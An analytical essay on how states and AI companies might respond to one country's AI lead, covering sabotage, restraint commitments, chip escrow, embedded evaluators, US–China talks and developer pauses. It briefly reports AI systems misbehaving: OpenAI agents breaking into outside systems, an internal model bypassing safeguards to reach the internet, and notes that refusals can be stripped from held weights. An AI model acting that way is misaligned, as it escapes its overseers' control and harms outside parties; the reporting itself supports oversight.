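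Such measures work best early. In RAND's simulations of economic divergence, strong denial prevented a hundredfold income gap in 12% of the runs with an intelligence explosion when the denial started late, and in about a quarter when it started early. If we use those figures for k and keep q at 0.3 and r at 0.5, late denial is worth at most 1.8% of what is at stake, and early denial at most about 3.8%. These estimates are only rough, because a hundredfold income gap is not the same as a decisive military advantage. But peaceful denial carries a much lower risk of war than an attack, so a government might reasonably choose it even if it is less likely to succeed.

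A national AI programme can close the gap or at least provide a substitute for the leader's systems, but it takes years and needs chips, electricity and skilled people. It may also alarm the leader, which could see a crash programme as a threat to its position. RAND found that a monopolist is the more likely attacker, which suggests that a follower would be safest if it caught up before the leader had AGI, and in most danger if it was about to catch up soon afterwards.

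In public, China has favoured this milder course. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 objected to technological monopolies and to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. Neither statement threatened sabotage, but governments rarely announce covert action in advance, and a country that is behind has an interest in calling for the leader to share.

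### States that cannot catch up

Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and capable hackers but no AI developer near the frontier. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leader, because it can't compete. It would lose less if everyone's AI progress slowed down, and the leader could do little damage to a Russian AI industry in retaliation. President Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and that he wouldn't want anyone to have a monopoly.

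A state that can't match a leader's AI can still try to make sure that no AI could disarm it. Russia's past behaviour suggests this response. Fearon notes that worries about America's missile defences, and its withdrawal from the treaty limiting them, seem to have encouraged Russia to develop weapons that such defences can't stop. One is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. Building such weapons is far less provocative than attacking a data centre, although it adds to the number of nuclear weapons that could be launched by mistake.

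Middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea have neither Russia's arsenal nor China's resources. For most of them, an attack would be pointless and reckless. If an attack had a 5% chance of removing the danger, and q and r were again 0.3 and 0.5, it would be worthwhile only if the attacker's losses from it were no more than 0.75% of what was at stake. Most middle powers are also allies of the United States, so they would put r much lower than China would.

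Some middle powers have leverage because the leading developer depends on their companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies produce much of the memory that AI processors need. So far, the Netherlands has used this position to help the United States by barring ASML from selling its best machines to China. In principle, it could pressure a leading American developer instead. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and Dutch security depends on the American alliance, so the Netherlands could hardly do this alone.

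A coalition would be in a stronger position. Its members could pool money for a shared developer, or agree that none of them would supply the leader unless it guaranteed all of them access to its models. But the larger the coalition, the more each member could gain by making a private deal with the leader, so the coalition would have a commitment problem of its own. Countries that have only money or electricity to offer may do better to host the leader's data centres. Hosting gives them some influence over the leader, though it could gradually move its most important work home.

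A middle power that stopped trusting its allies might decide it needed nuclear weapons. If AI makes conventional armies useless against the leading AI power but leaves nuclear deterrence intact, nuclear weapons become more valuable to every country that lacks them. Several middle powers have the technical skill to build them within a few years. But the leading AI power or a nervous neighbour might attack before they finished, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

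## Commitments that could make a lead acceptable

A leader can make sabotage, embargoes and new nuclear programmes less likely by persuading other states that it won't use its lead to destroy them. Under this strategy, which Patell and Guest call restraint, the leader keeps building powerful AI but commits not to threaten any rival's survival, even if it becomes able to. Some Americans would say this concedes too much to adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is in the United States' own interest, since a preventive war would do the country great harm even if it won.

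The commitment is credible only if rivals expect the leader to keep it on the day when breaking it would pay best.

### Four costly signals

Rivals learn little from a promise that requires no sacrifice, because a leader that planned to attack them would make the same promise. Patell and Guest therefore examine four kinds of costly signal, as classified by the political scientist Kai Quek. The four differ in when the leader bears the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost.

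| Signal | When the leader pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A president publicly vows never to use AI against another country's sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | The government spends billions on research into making models respect sovereignty |
| Installment cost | Later, once or repeatedly | None | The government commits itself to funding a permanent office that audits military AI |
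| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | The government puts AI chips in another country's hands and loses them if it attacks |

Sunk and installment costs are poor evidence of restraint, because an aggressive leader would make any payment that a restrained one would make. Suppose a preventive war would cost the leader $2 trillion, and dominating its rival would be worth $4 trillion to an aggressive leader but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would pay up to $2 trillion to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to $6 trillion, because avoiding the war would also give it the chance to dominate its rival.

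Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they change what the leader gains by breaking its word. A foreclosure guarantee removes the option of breaking it. For example, the leader could build only AI systems that refuse to help plan a disarming strike, no matter who asks. Rivals would no longer need to judge the leader's motives, but they would have to be sure that the refusals were reliable and that the leader had no secret systems that lacked this safeguard.

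### How a growing lead undermines a promise

Patell and Guest call the first difficulty the power shift problem. A penalty that is large by today's standards may be small compared with what the leader could gain once it is far more powerful.

Their appendix describes a game with three moves. The leader first attaches a penalty to breaking its promise. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If it doesn't, the leader acquires a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. In this game, the promise restrains an aggressive leader only if

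V ≤ m

where V is what the leader would gain by using its advantage and m is the penalty.

Suppose a US president promises not to use AI to overthrow foreign governments. Suppose also that breaking the promise would lose the United States trade and alliances worth $4 trillion. Overthrowing a particular rival would be worth only $1 trillion today, because the rival could still fight back. As the American lead grew, the gain would double each year. The penalty would fall by a quarter each year, because the United States would need its trading partners and allies less.

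| | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the promise | $1 trillion | $2 trillion | $4 trillion | $8 trillion |
| Penalty | $4 trillion | $3 trillion | $2.25 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Would an aggressive president keep it? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The promise fails within two years. Even if the penalty stayed at $4 trillion, it would be too small by the third year. A rival that foresees this gets little reassurance today, even though keeping the promise is currently in the leader's interest. To reassure the rival, the leader would need a penalty that matched the largest gain it might ever expect from breaking the promise.

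Reputation is unlikely to make a leader's promise credible. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a leader that has outgrown them may not need their cooperation. If it ruled as a tyrant, it would still give up the chance to be an admired and prosperous partner, but Patell and Guest think this loss is probably too small to make the promise credible by itself.

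A penalty could also help rivals tell what kind of leader they face, if an aggressive leader would refuse to accept it. An aggressive leader would refuse only under unusual conditions. The penalty must exceed the gain plus the cost of war, so if the gain is $4 trillion and a war costs $2 trillion, it must be more than $6 trillion. The leader must also be so afraid of losing an unused advantage that it would rather fight at once than behave well. Otherwise it would accept the penalty and wait, just as a restrained leader would.

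### When the leader's aims change

The second difficulty is that the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A rival may also suspect that anyone who came close to absolute power would grow more aggressive.

In their model, a rival that trusts the present leader still holds off only if

p ≤ c / L

where p is the chance that the leader turns aggressive before it gets its advantage, c is the cost of a preventive war to the rival and L is what the rival would lose if the leader attacked. If c is 10 and L is 100, the rival accepts a chance of up to 10%. Suppose that each new president has a 6% chance of being willing to break the promise. The risk is 6% after one change of president but almost 12% after two, so the rival would trust the promise for only one succession.

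The model assumes the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage. If the rival thinks there is only a 30% chance of that, it can accept a p of up to 33%, and the same promise would last through six changes of president. This is why Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases than about the hardest one. Restraint only has to keep a rival's fear below the threshold for preventive action.

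Patell and Guest argue that a change of type can also defeat a promise backed by a penalty, but their own model gives this claim less support. A penalty large enough to stop an aggressive leader also stops a restrained leader who later becomes aggressive. It would fail only if the new leader valued conquest more than anyone had allowed for. Changes of personnel are therefore most dangerous to promises that rest on a leader's character. President Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, predicted at his November 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping that the two countries would never have a problem while he and Xi were in power (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

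### Rules for models and officials

None of the concrete proposals for showing restraint does well on cost, verification and lasting force all at once.

| Proposal | Cost to the leader | Whether rivals could check it | How long it would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty rules for models | Low to draft, higher if the armed forces lose useful tools | They could read the rules but not easily confirm the training | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
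| Limits on internal use | Delay and political conflict | They could read the laws but not see secret programmes | Until officials repeal or evade the limits |
| Chips in escrow | High | They could count the chips | While the chips remain valuable to the leader |
| Weapons that cannot strike first | Very high | Only with intrusive inspection | Until the leader builds other weapons |
| Shared defences | Loss of some military advantage | They could test what they receive | Until the leader finds a new form of attack |

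A model specification sets out how a developer intends its model to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding to it respect for other countries' sovereignty, a principle the United States has already accepted in the UN Charter. Even an imperfect rule would be a public statement of intent, and deleting it could serve as a warning.

But training doesn't reliably make a model follow its specification, and anyone who holds the model's parameters can cheaply remove its refusals. A rival would need to know that the copy on a military computer still had them. A model that refused to plan an attack might still help design better submarine sensors, which the armed forces could then use without the model. Each generation of AI also helps build the next, so the restriction would have to pass from one model to its successors. A method for ensuring this would itself be dangerous, because it could lock in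 bad rules as firmly as good ones.

Patell and Guest also consider building controls into AI chips, which might stop a system from having certain dangerous capabilities. The designers of one such scheme think the technology could take several years to develop.

American policy currently opposes developers' limits on military use. The Pentagon wouldn't accept even Anthropic's two restrictions. A foreign ministry that followed that dispute would doubt that a developer could maintain a much broader refusal during a war.

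Limits on internal use apply to the people who operate the models. The government could restrict access to versions without safeguards, audit their use and allow changes to a model's specification only through a public process. Patell and Guest propose similar changes to Special Access Programs, which protect the Defense Department's most sensitive technology. The defense secretary can currently waive normal reporting for such a programme, so only a few senior committee members and staff in Congress learn about it. The department or Congress could end these waivers for weapons developed with AI.

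Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Which attacks this covered would depend heavily on the wording. A bill introduced in 2014 applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An attack by autonomous systems that lasted an afternoon would have met neither condition. Presidents have also ordered air strikes on Libya, Syria and Iran without asking Congress first.

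Covert action leaves another gap. The president normally has to notify the intelligence committees of Congress within 48 hours of approving an operation and before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders and keep renewing that limit. Patell and Guest suggest fixed deadlines and wider notification.

These limits would give opponents of an attack time to object, which makes them most useful against a reckless president acting alone. They would do little to prevent an attack that Congress supported. Announcing them could also alarm rivals by suggesting that new AI weapons were close.

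### Escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner meets agreed conditions. The leader could deposit money, but Patell and Guest point out that it could wait until it got the money back and then attack. They prefer AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep a large number of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

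The power shift problem makes it hard to choose the amount. In the example above, chips worth $3 trillion to the leader would be enough to restrain an aggressive president after one year but not after two. The leader could add more chips as it grew, and would have to replace old ones as they lost value. But it could stop adding them just when rivals most needed the reassurance.

A leader strong enough to defeat a rival might also use force to take back the chips it keeps in a host country. To prevent this, the host would have to be able to destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack. The leader would then need to strike two countries at once, which is harder but not impossible. The leader would also have to trust the host not to destroy the chips by mistake or use them for blackmail.

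A variation called automatic degradation needs no third party. Evidence of a first strike would trigger a mechanism that locked or destroyed some of the attacker's own assets, such as the power supply to its military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. That mechanism was used in 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognise the result. If governments can dispute a legal trigger, they would be very reluctant to accept a physical one connected to their own power supply, which a false alarm or a hacker could set off.

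### Shared defences

In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, which are weapons that can be used only for defence. A missile might work only after sensors had confirmed an enemy attack, or disable itself if it entered another country's airspace. The second version is more practical because the missile only has to detect its own location. Working out who started a war is much harder, and both sides would have reasons to deceive the sensors.

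Patell and Guest note that active shields would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, since the United States could otherwise attack with ordinary weapons. Rivals would also need to confirm that nobody had removed the restrictions or built unrestricted replacements, and few governments would allow inspections that thorough.

A leader could instead help its rivals defend themselves. President Reagan offered to share America's planned missile shield with the Soviet Union. When he repeated the offer at Reykjavik in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share dairy equipment. He had no reason to rely on technology that didn't exist yet and that a later president could withhold.

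Help with cyber defence would be easier to believe because the leader could deliver it at once. The leader could give a rival's experts access to a model that finds software flaws. The experts could confirm and fix each flaw themselves, and the fixes would still protect the rival if the leader later turned hostile. But the rival would be very unlikely to let an American model into its nuclear command network, and it could also use the model to look for flaws in American systems.

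Rivals can also offer restraint in return. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to be enough, so he also wants each to be able to survive an attack and retaliate. A follower with that ability would depend less on the leader keeping its promise. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give both sides time to test smaller promises before relying on large ones.

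### What a company can promise

A company can reduce what others stand to lose from its success, though it can't promise that its government will show restraint. The simplest way is to sell its best models widely, as one of Cotra's remedies would require. Customers then gain from each advance, and competitors can study it.

Offering access to a model is a weak commitment because the company can withdraw it, or its government can cut it off overnight, as happened with Fable 5 in June. Releasing the model's parameters is a much stronger one. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so neither a new chief executive nor a new president could break the promise. But the promise covers only that model, so its value falls as newer models come out, and criminals could keep copies of the model too.

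A company could also adopt a windfall clause, which is a promise made in advance to give away part of any profits above some extremely high level. The promise costs almost nothing today because nobody expects to reach that level soon. But by the time the company owed large sums, it would also be powerful enough to resist paying them.

OpenAI's history illustrates the problem. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money and promised everything above that to its nonprofit parent. The limit seemed remote. As OpenAI grew and needed far more capital, new investors wanted the limit removed, and the company abolished it in its October 2025 restructuring. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26% instead. That stake may be very valuable, but the public lost its claim to nearly all of the most extreme profits.

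Shares in the leader would be a more durable commitment than a promise to donate, because a foreign government or public fund that already held them could sue if the company tried to cancel them. The holder would also profit if the leader pulled ahead. But non-voting shares would give the holder no say over how the leader used its power, and courts in the leader's own country would decide any dispute.

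### Intelsat

Countries other than the United States had both shares and votes in the satellite organisation Intelsat. In the early 1960s, the United States was the only country that could soon build a worldwide system of communications satellites. But it needed partners, because a telephone call by satellite requires a ground station at each end. In August 1964 it founded Intelsat with other countries, mostly in Western Europe.

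Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, represented the United States and held 61% of the shares. Western European countries held about 30%. Comsat also managed the system, and the agreement guaranteed that its share would stay above half as new members joined. Votes were proportional to shares, but important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than Comsat's vote. The United States could therefore block any such decision but couldn't pass one alone, and the Western Europeans could also block one if they voted together.

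The other members accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The 1964 agreements were interim, and negotiations on permanent ones opened in 1969. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, tied each member's share to its use of the system, limited any member to 40% of the votes and phased out Comsat's role as manager. By about 1980, the American share had fallen to roughly a quarter.

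Intelsat grew to more than 80 members by 1973, but some countries still wanted an alternative. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik. France and West Germany built their own satellite, Symphonie, but needed an American rocket to launch it. The United States had shared control of Intelsat's satellites but not of its own rockets, and it agreed to launch Symphonie only if the satellite would not compete commercially with Intelsat. This strengthened the case for a European rocket. The allies decided not to depend on the United States for either satellites or rockets, and Ariane first flew in 1979.

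An AI version of Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, could give other countries shares in the leading developer, guaranteed access to its models, and votes that increased on a fixed schedule, but it would be harder to sustain. America's technological lead in satellites shrank along with its formal power in Intelsat, so it gave up little that it could have kept for long. An AI leader whose advantage was growing would have more reason to break the agreement each year. Intelsat's American managers also couldn't have used its satellites to overthrow another member's government, as an AI leader might be able to do with its models. This arrangement therefore suits allies who fear exclusion better than adversaries who fear for their survival. It would work best if the leader signed while it still needed the others' money, chips or electricity.

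### Evaluators inside the companies

Intelsat's members could follow its affairs through its governing board, but outsiders have no such view of an AI company and can't easily check whether it keeps its promises. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading companies. Anthropic committed to this, with employee-like access for the evaluators, and on the same day Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

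Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it would pay directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine.

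The arrangement that followed is much stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe in general terms what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic compares this to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can end the arrangement.

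OpenAI has done less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, described by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed.
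- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors will see unreleased models, training data and source code, so the agreements improve on ordinary pre-release testing. But they are short, they restrict whom the assessors can talk to, and none of them covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

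OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord that AI companies had signed at the White House in September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. Three safety researchers it had recently fired regard this as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. The published terms support their view, though as former employees in a dispute with the company they aren't neutral. thezvi also thinks the agreements fall well short of the pledge, but welcomes them as a possible first step.

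An evaluator could help rivals most by reporting how far a leader's hidden models are ahead of its public ones. METR's terms at Anthropic might allow it to say something about this, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both arrangements focus on whether models behave safely rather than on what the company or its government intends to do with them. China would have little reason to rely on an American nonprofit to assess those intentions.

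Evaluators strengthen a company's other commitments. If they can publish freely, they are more likely to catch the company breaking one, and expelling them would itself warn rivals. That warning would help only if rivals still had time to respond.

### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI directly. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for their governments to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

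On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

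In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for the channel to work, each government must first make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to share. They would likely use the channel if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. OpenAI's agents have already broken into outside systems, so the channel could soon be useful. A prompt explanation might stop China from mistaking an American company's accident for an attack by the American government.

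Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called more generally for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

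An agreement on human control reduces the risk of an accidental war, but it doesn't restrain a leader that deliberately uses AI to disarm its rival, since its president could order the attack in person. Neither side has described a way to check compliance. A government could technically comply by having an officer approve whatever the AI recommended.

The meeting also did little to persuade China that the United States would let it catch up. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September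 summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows, because China is still near enough to believe it can catch up.

Patell and Guest would class most of this as cheap talk, but they see several uses for diplomacy. Regular meetings let each side notice if the other's aims are changing, which helps with the type shift problem. They also let the leader find out whether its promises are having any effect before a frightened rival acts. And governments that already have a working channel could negotiate more demanding commitments, such as escrow or inspections, faster than those that had to create one during a crisis. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they may also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.

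## How a leader's conduct steadies or unsettles the field

Rivals judge a leader by how it uses its lead as well as by what it promises. They can see whether it helps others defend themselves, how hard it races and whether its systems harm anyone. A leader that does useful things nobody else will do may be easier to tolerate than a close contest between equals.

### Whether order needs a single leader

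The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because no country was stabilising the world economy. Some country had to keep its market open to foreign goods when prices collapsed, keep lending abroad during the downturn and rescue banks in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to by 1931, when Austria's largest bank failed, and the United States, which had the money, refused. Political scientists developed the argument into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an international system is most stable when one state dominates it.

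The theory depends on public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay. Suppose such a good costs 100 and is worth 300 to the whole group. A leader that receives half the benefit gets 150, so it will pay the full cost even if nobody else contributes. If its share falls to a quarter, it gets only 75 and won't pay alone.

Duncan Snidal argued in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that cooperation can survive the leader's decline. Suppose two states each receive a quarter of the benefit of a public good, and their combined share exceeds its cost. They do better by splitting the cost than by going without, even if everyone else pays nothing. Each may hope the other will pay, but in a small group it is easy to see who isn't contributing. Snidal also doubted that a dominant state would be generous, since a state strong enough to supply a public good alone can usually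 force others to pay for it.

AI has a small group of this kind. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. But some public goods need more cooperation than others. A developer can find flaws in widely used software on its own, and everyone who runs that software is safer once its makers fix them. Slowing the field down requires cooperation, because competitors can carry on without a developer that slows down.

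### How much caution a lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can speed up by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

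Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the team's enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is

s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead over the second team, and s can't exceed 1. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so that the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, giving it slightly less than a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, it has a 40% chance of seeing a rival's success, which is worth 0.5 to it. That is also worth 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level of almost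 0.3 and would do better by racing.

A leader can therefore afford twice as much caution if its lead doubles or if enmity halves.

The paper plots one case where μ and e are both 1. With two teams, the average lead is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 2/3. With five teams, the best two are usually closer together, so the average lead falls to 1/6 and the chance of disaster rises to 5/6. If neither of two teams knew anyone's capability, including its own, the chance would be only 1/2, because teams take more risks when they know that a rival is close.

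These numbers are so high because, with μ at 1, a team gains as much by abandoning all precautions as it would by going from the lowest capability to the highest. If μ were 4, so that capability mattered much more than skipping precautions, the chance of disaster with two teams would be about 23%. In the model, each team also chooses its precautions only once and its capability never changes, whereas real developers learn from each other and can change course after an accident.

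The model suggests that public rankings of AI systems could do harm by showing developers how close their competitors are. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. A foreign government that can't see how far ahead the leading developer is may also assume the worst.

### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to release it to the public. The company set up a programme called Project Glasswing to give access to large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could look for flaws and repair them before attackers had a comparable tool.

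Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the closest AI has come to Kindleberger's stabiliser, because Anthropic bore much of the burden and people who had never dealt with the company benefited.

The scheme depended on the developer's lead. If a competitor had released an equally capable model in April, attackers would have had it before the software companies finished their repairs. A developer with a two-week lead could have given the companies no more than that to make repairs.

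Anthropic could keep using Mythos in its own research, as it could with Fable 5 during that model's suspension, so the same decision could protect outsiders and widen the hidden gap between the leader and everyone else. Anthropic also chose who got access, and its main partners were American. A Chinese bank that runs Linux benefits when someone repairs Linux, but Glasswing did nothing for software that only the bank uses. The National Security Agency began deploying Mythos that same month, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that American spies would learn of some flaws before anyone fixed them.

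### The price of a pause

A pause in training, unlike a delayed release, uses up the leader's technical lead. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks in August 2026 after its agents had behaved in alarming ways. Models have typically stayed at the top of Epoch's index for about seven weeks, so two weeks is about 29% of a typical lead.

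Anthropic's pause was longer, at least six weeks from November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of security and alignment, not to any incident.

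| Length of pause | Share of a seven-week lead | Share of a seven-month lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 29% | 7% |
| Six weeks | 86% | 20% |
| One year | More than seven times the lead | 1.7 times the lead |

The table assumes that the leader makes no progress during the pause and that its followers don't slow down. Neither was true in 2026. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said this pause hurt its competitive position. Its August pause evidently did not put it behind, since Astra still topped Epoch's index in September.

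Outsiders can't easily check such pauses. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic did tell investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month, which offers some corroboration because a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to the business, while Amodei's essay a month later presented it as evidence of responsibility.

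Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the pause. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* says the shares rose 16% on the day of the essay, but the company also joined the MSCI stock indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy.

### Why Anthropic ties pausing to its lead

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. The company would now hold back only if it had a significant lead. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

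The race model supports this argument. In it, a leader that takes more precautions than its lead allows loses to a team that takes fewer. But the model also predicts the most reckless behaviour when the leaders are almost level, which is when the policy requires least of Anthropic. If competitors reason the same way, nobody pauses. The policy also depends on Anthropic's own estimate of its lead, which it can base on AI models that nobody else has seen.

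Anthropic seems to have gone further in November than its policy required. Its best public model was level with OpenAI's on Epoch's index at the end of that month, so it had no significant public lead to give up, though it may have had a larger one in private. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

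A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. Amodei has said the delay will continue beyond January if he isn't satisfied with progress on security, but competitors that release better models in the meantime would make it harder to keep that promise.

### Setting the standard

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives his main argument for building AI at the frontier, which is that a leader can improve the behaviour of others. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies usually take more interest in the practice. He thinks the approach works best for the leader but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

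thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this draws competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices far too weak, so he thinks the exchange is a bad one. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

Events in 2026 give Amodei some support. On the day Anthropic offered to embed outside evaluators, OpenAI promised to match the offer, although it has since delivered less. But public concern was high at the time, and both companies had reason to look responsible. Practices that are popular or easy to adopt will probably spread more readily than ones that delay progress by months.

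Anthropic has since tried to set an example with a practice that requires more sacrifice. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. He wants Congress to impose a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer.

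The more the new model would speed up research, the more work Anthropic would lose by waiting. If the model made research 20% faster, a 14-day wait would lose Anthropic about three days of work at the old speed. If it made research ten times as fast, the wait would lose 126 days of work at that same old speed. The rule would therefore sacrifice little research now but much more just when AI began to improve itself quickly, which is also when a company would be most tempted to abandon it. Anthropic would also have to decide what counts as safety research, and many techniques that make a model more reliable also make it more capable.

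### The call for a joint slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that progress had become too fast for safety work to keep up. His proposal has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, he thought a slowdown made little sense. He now thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

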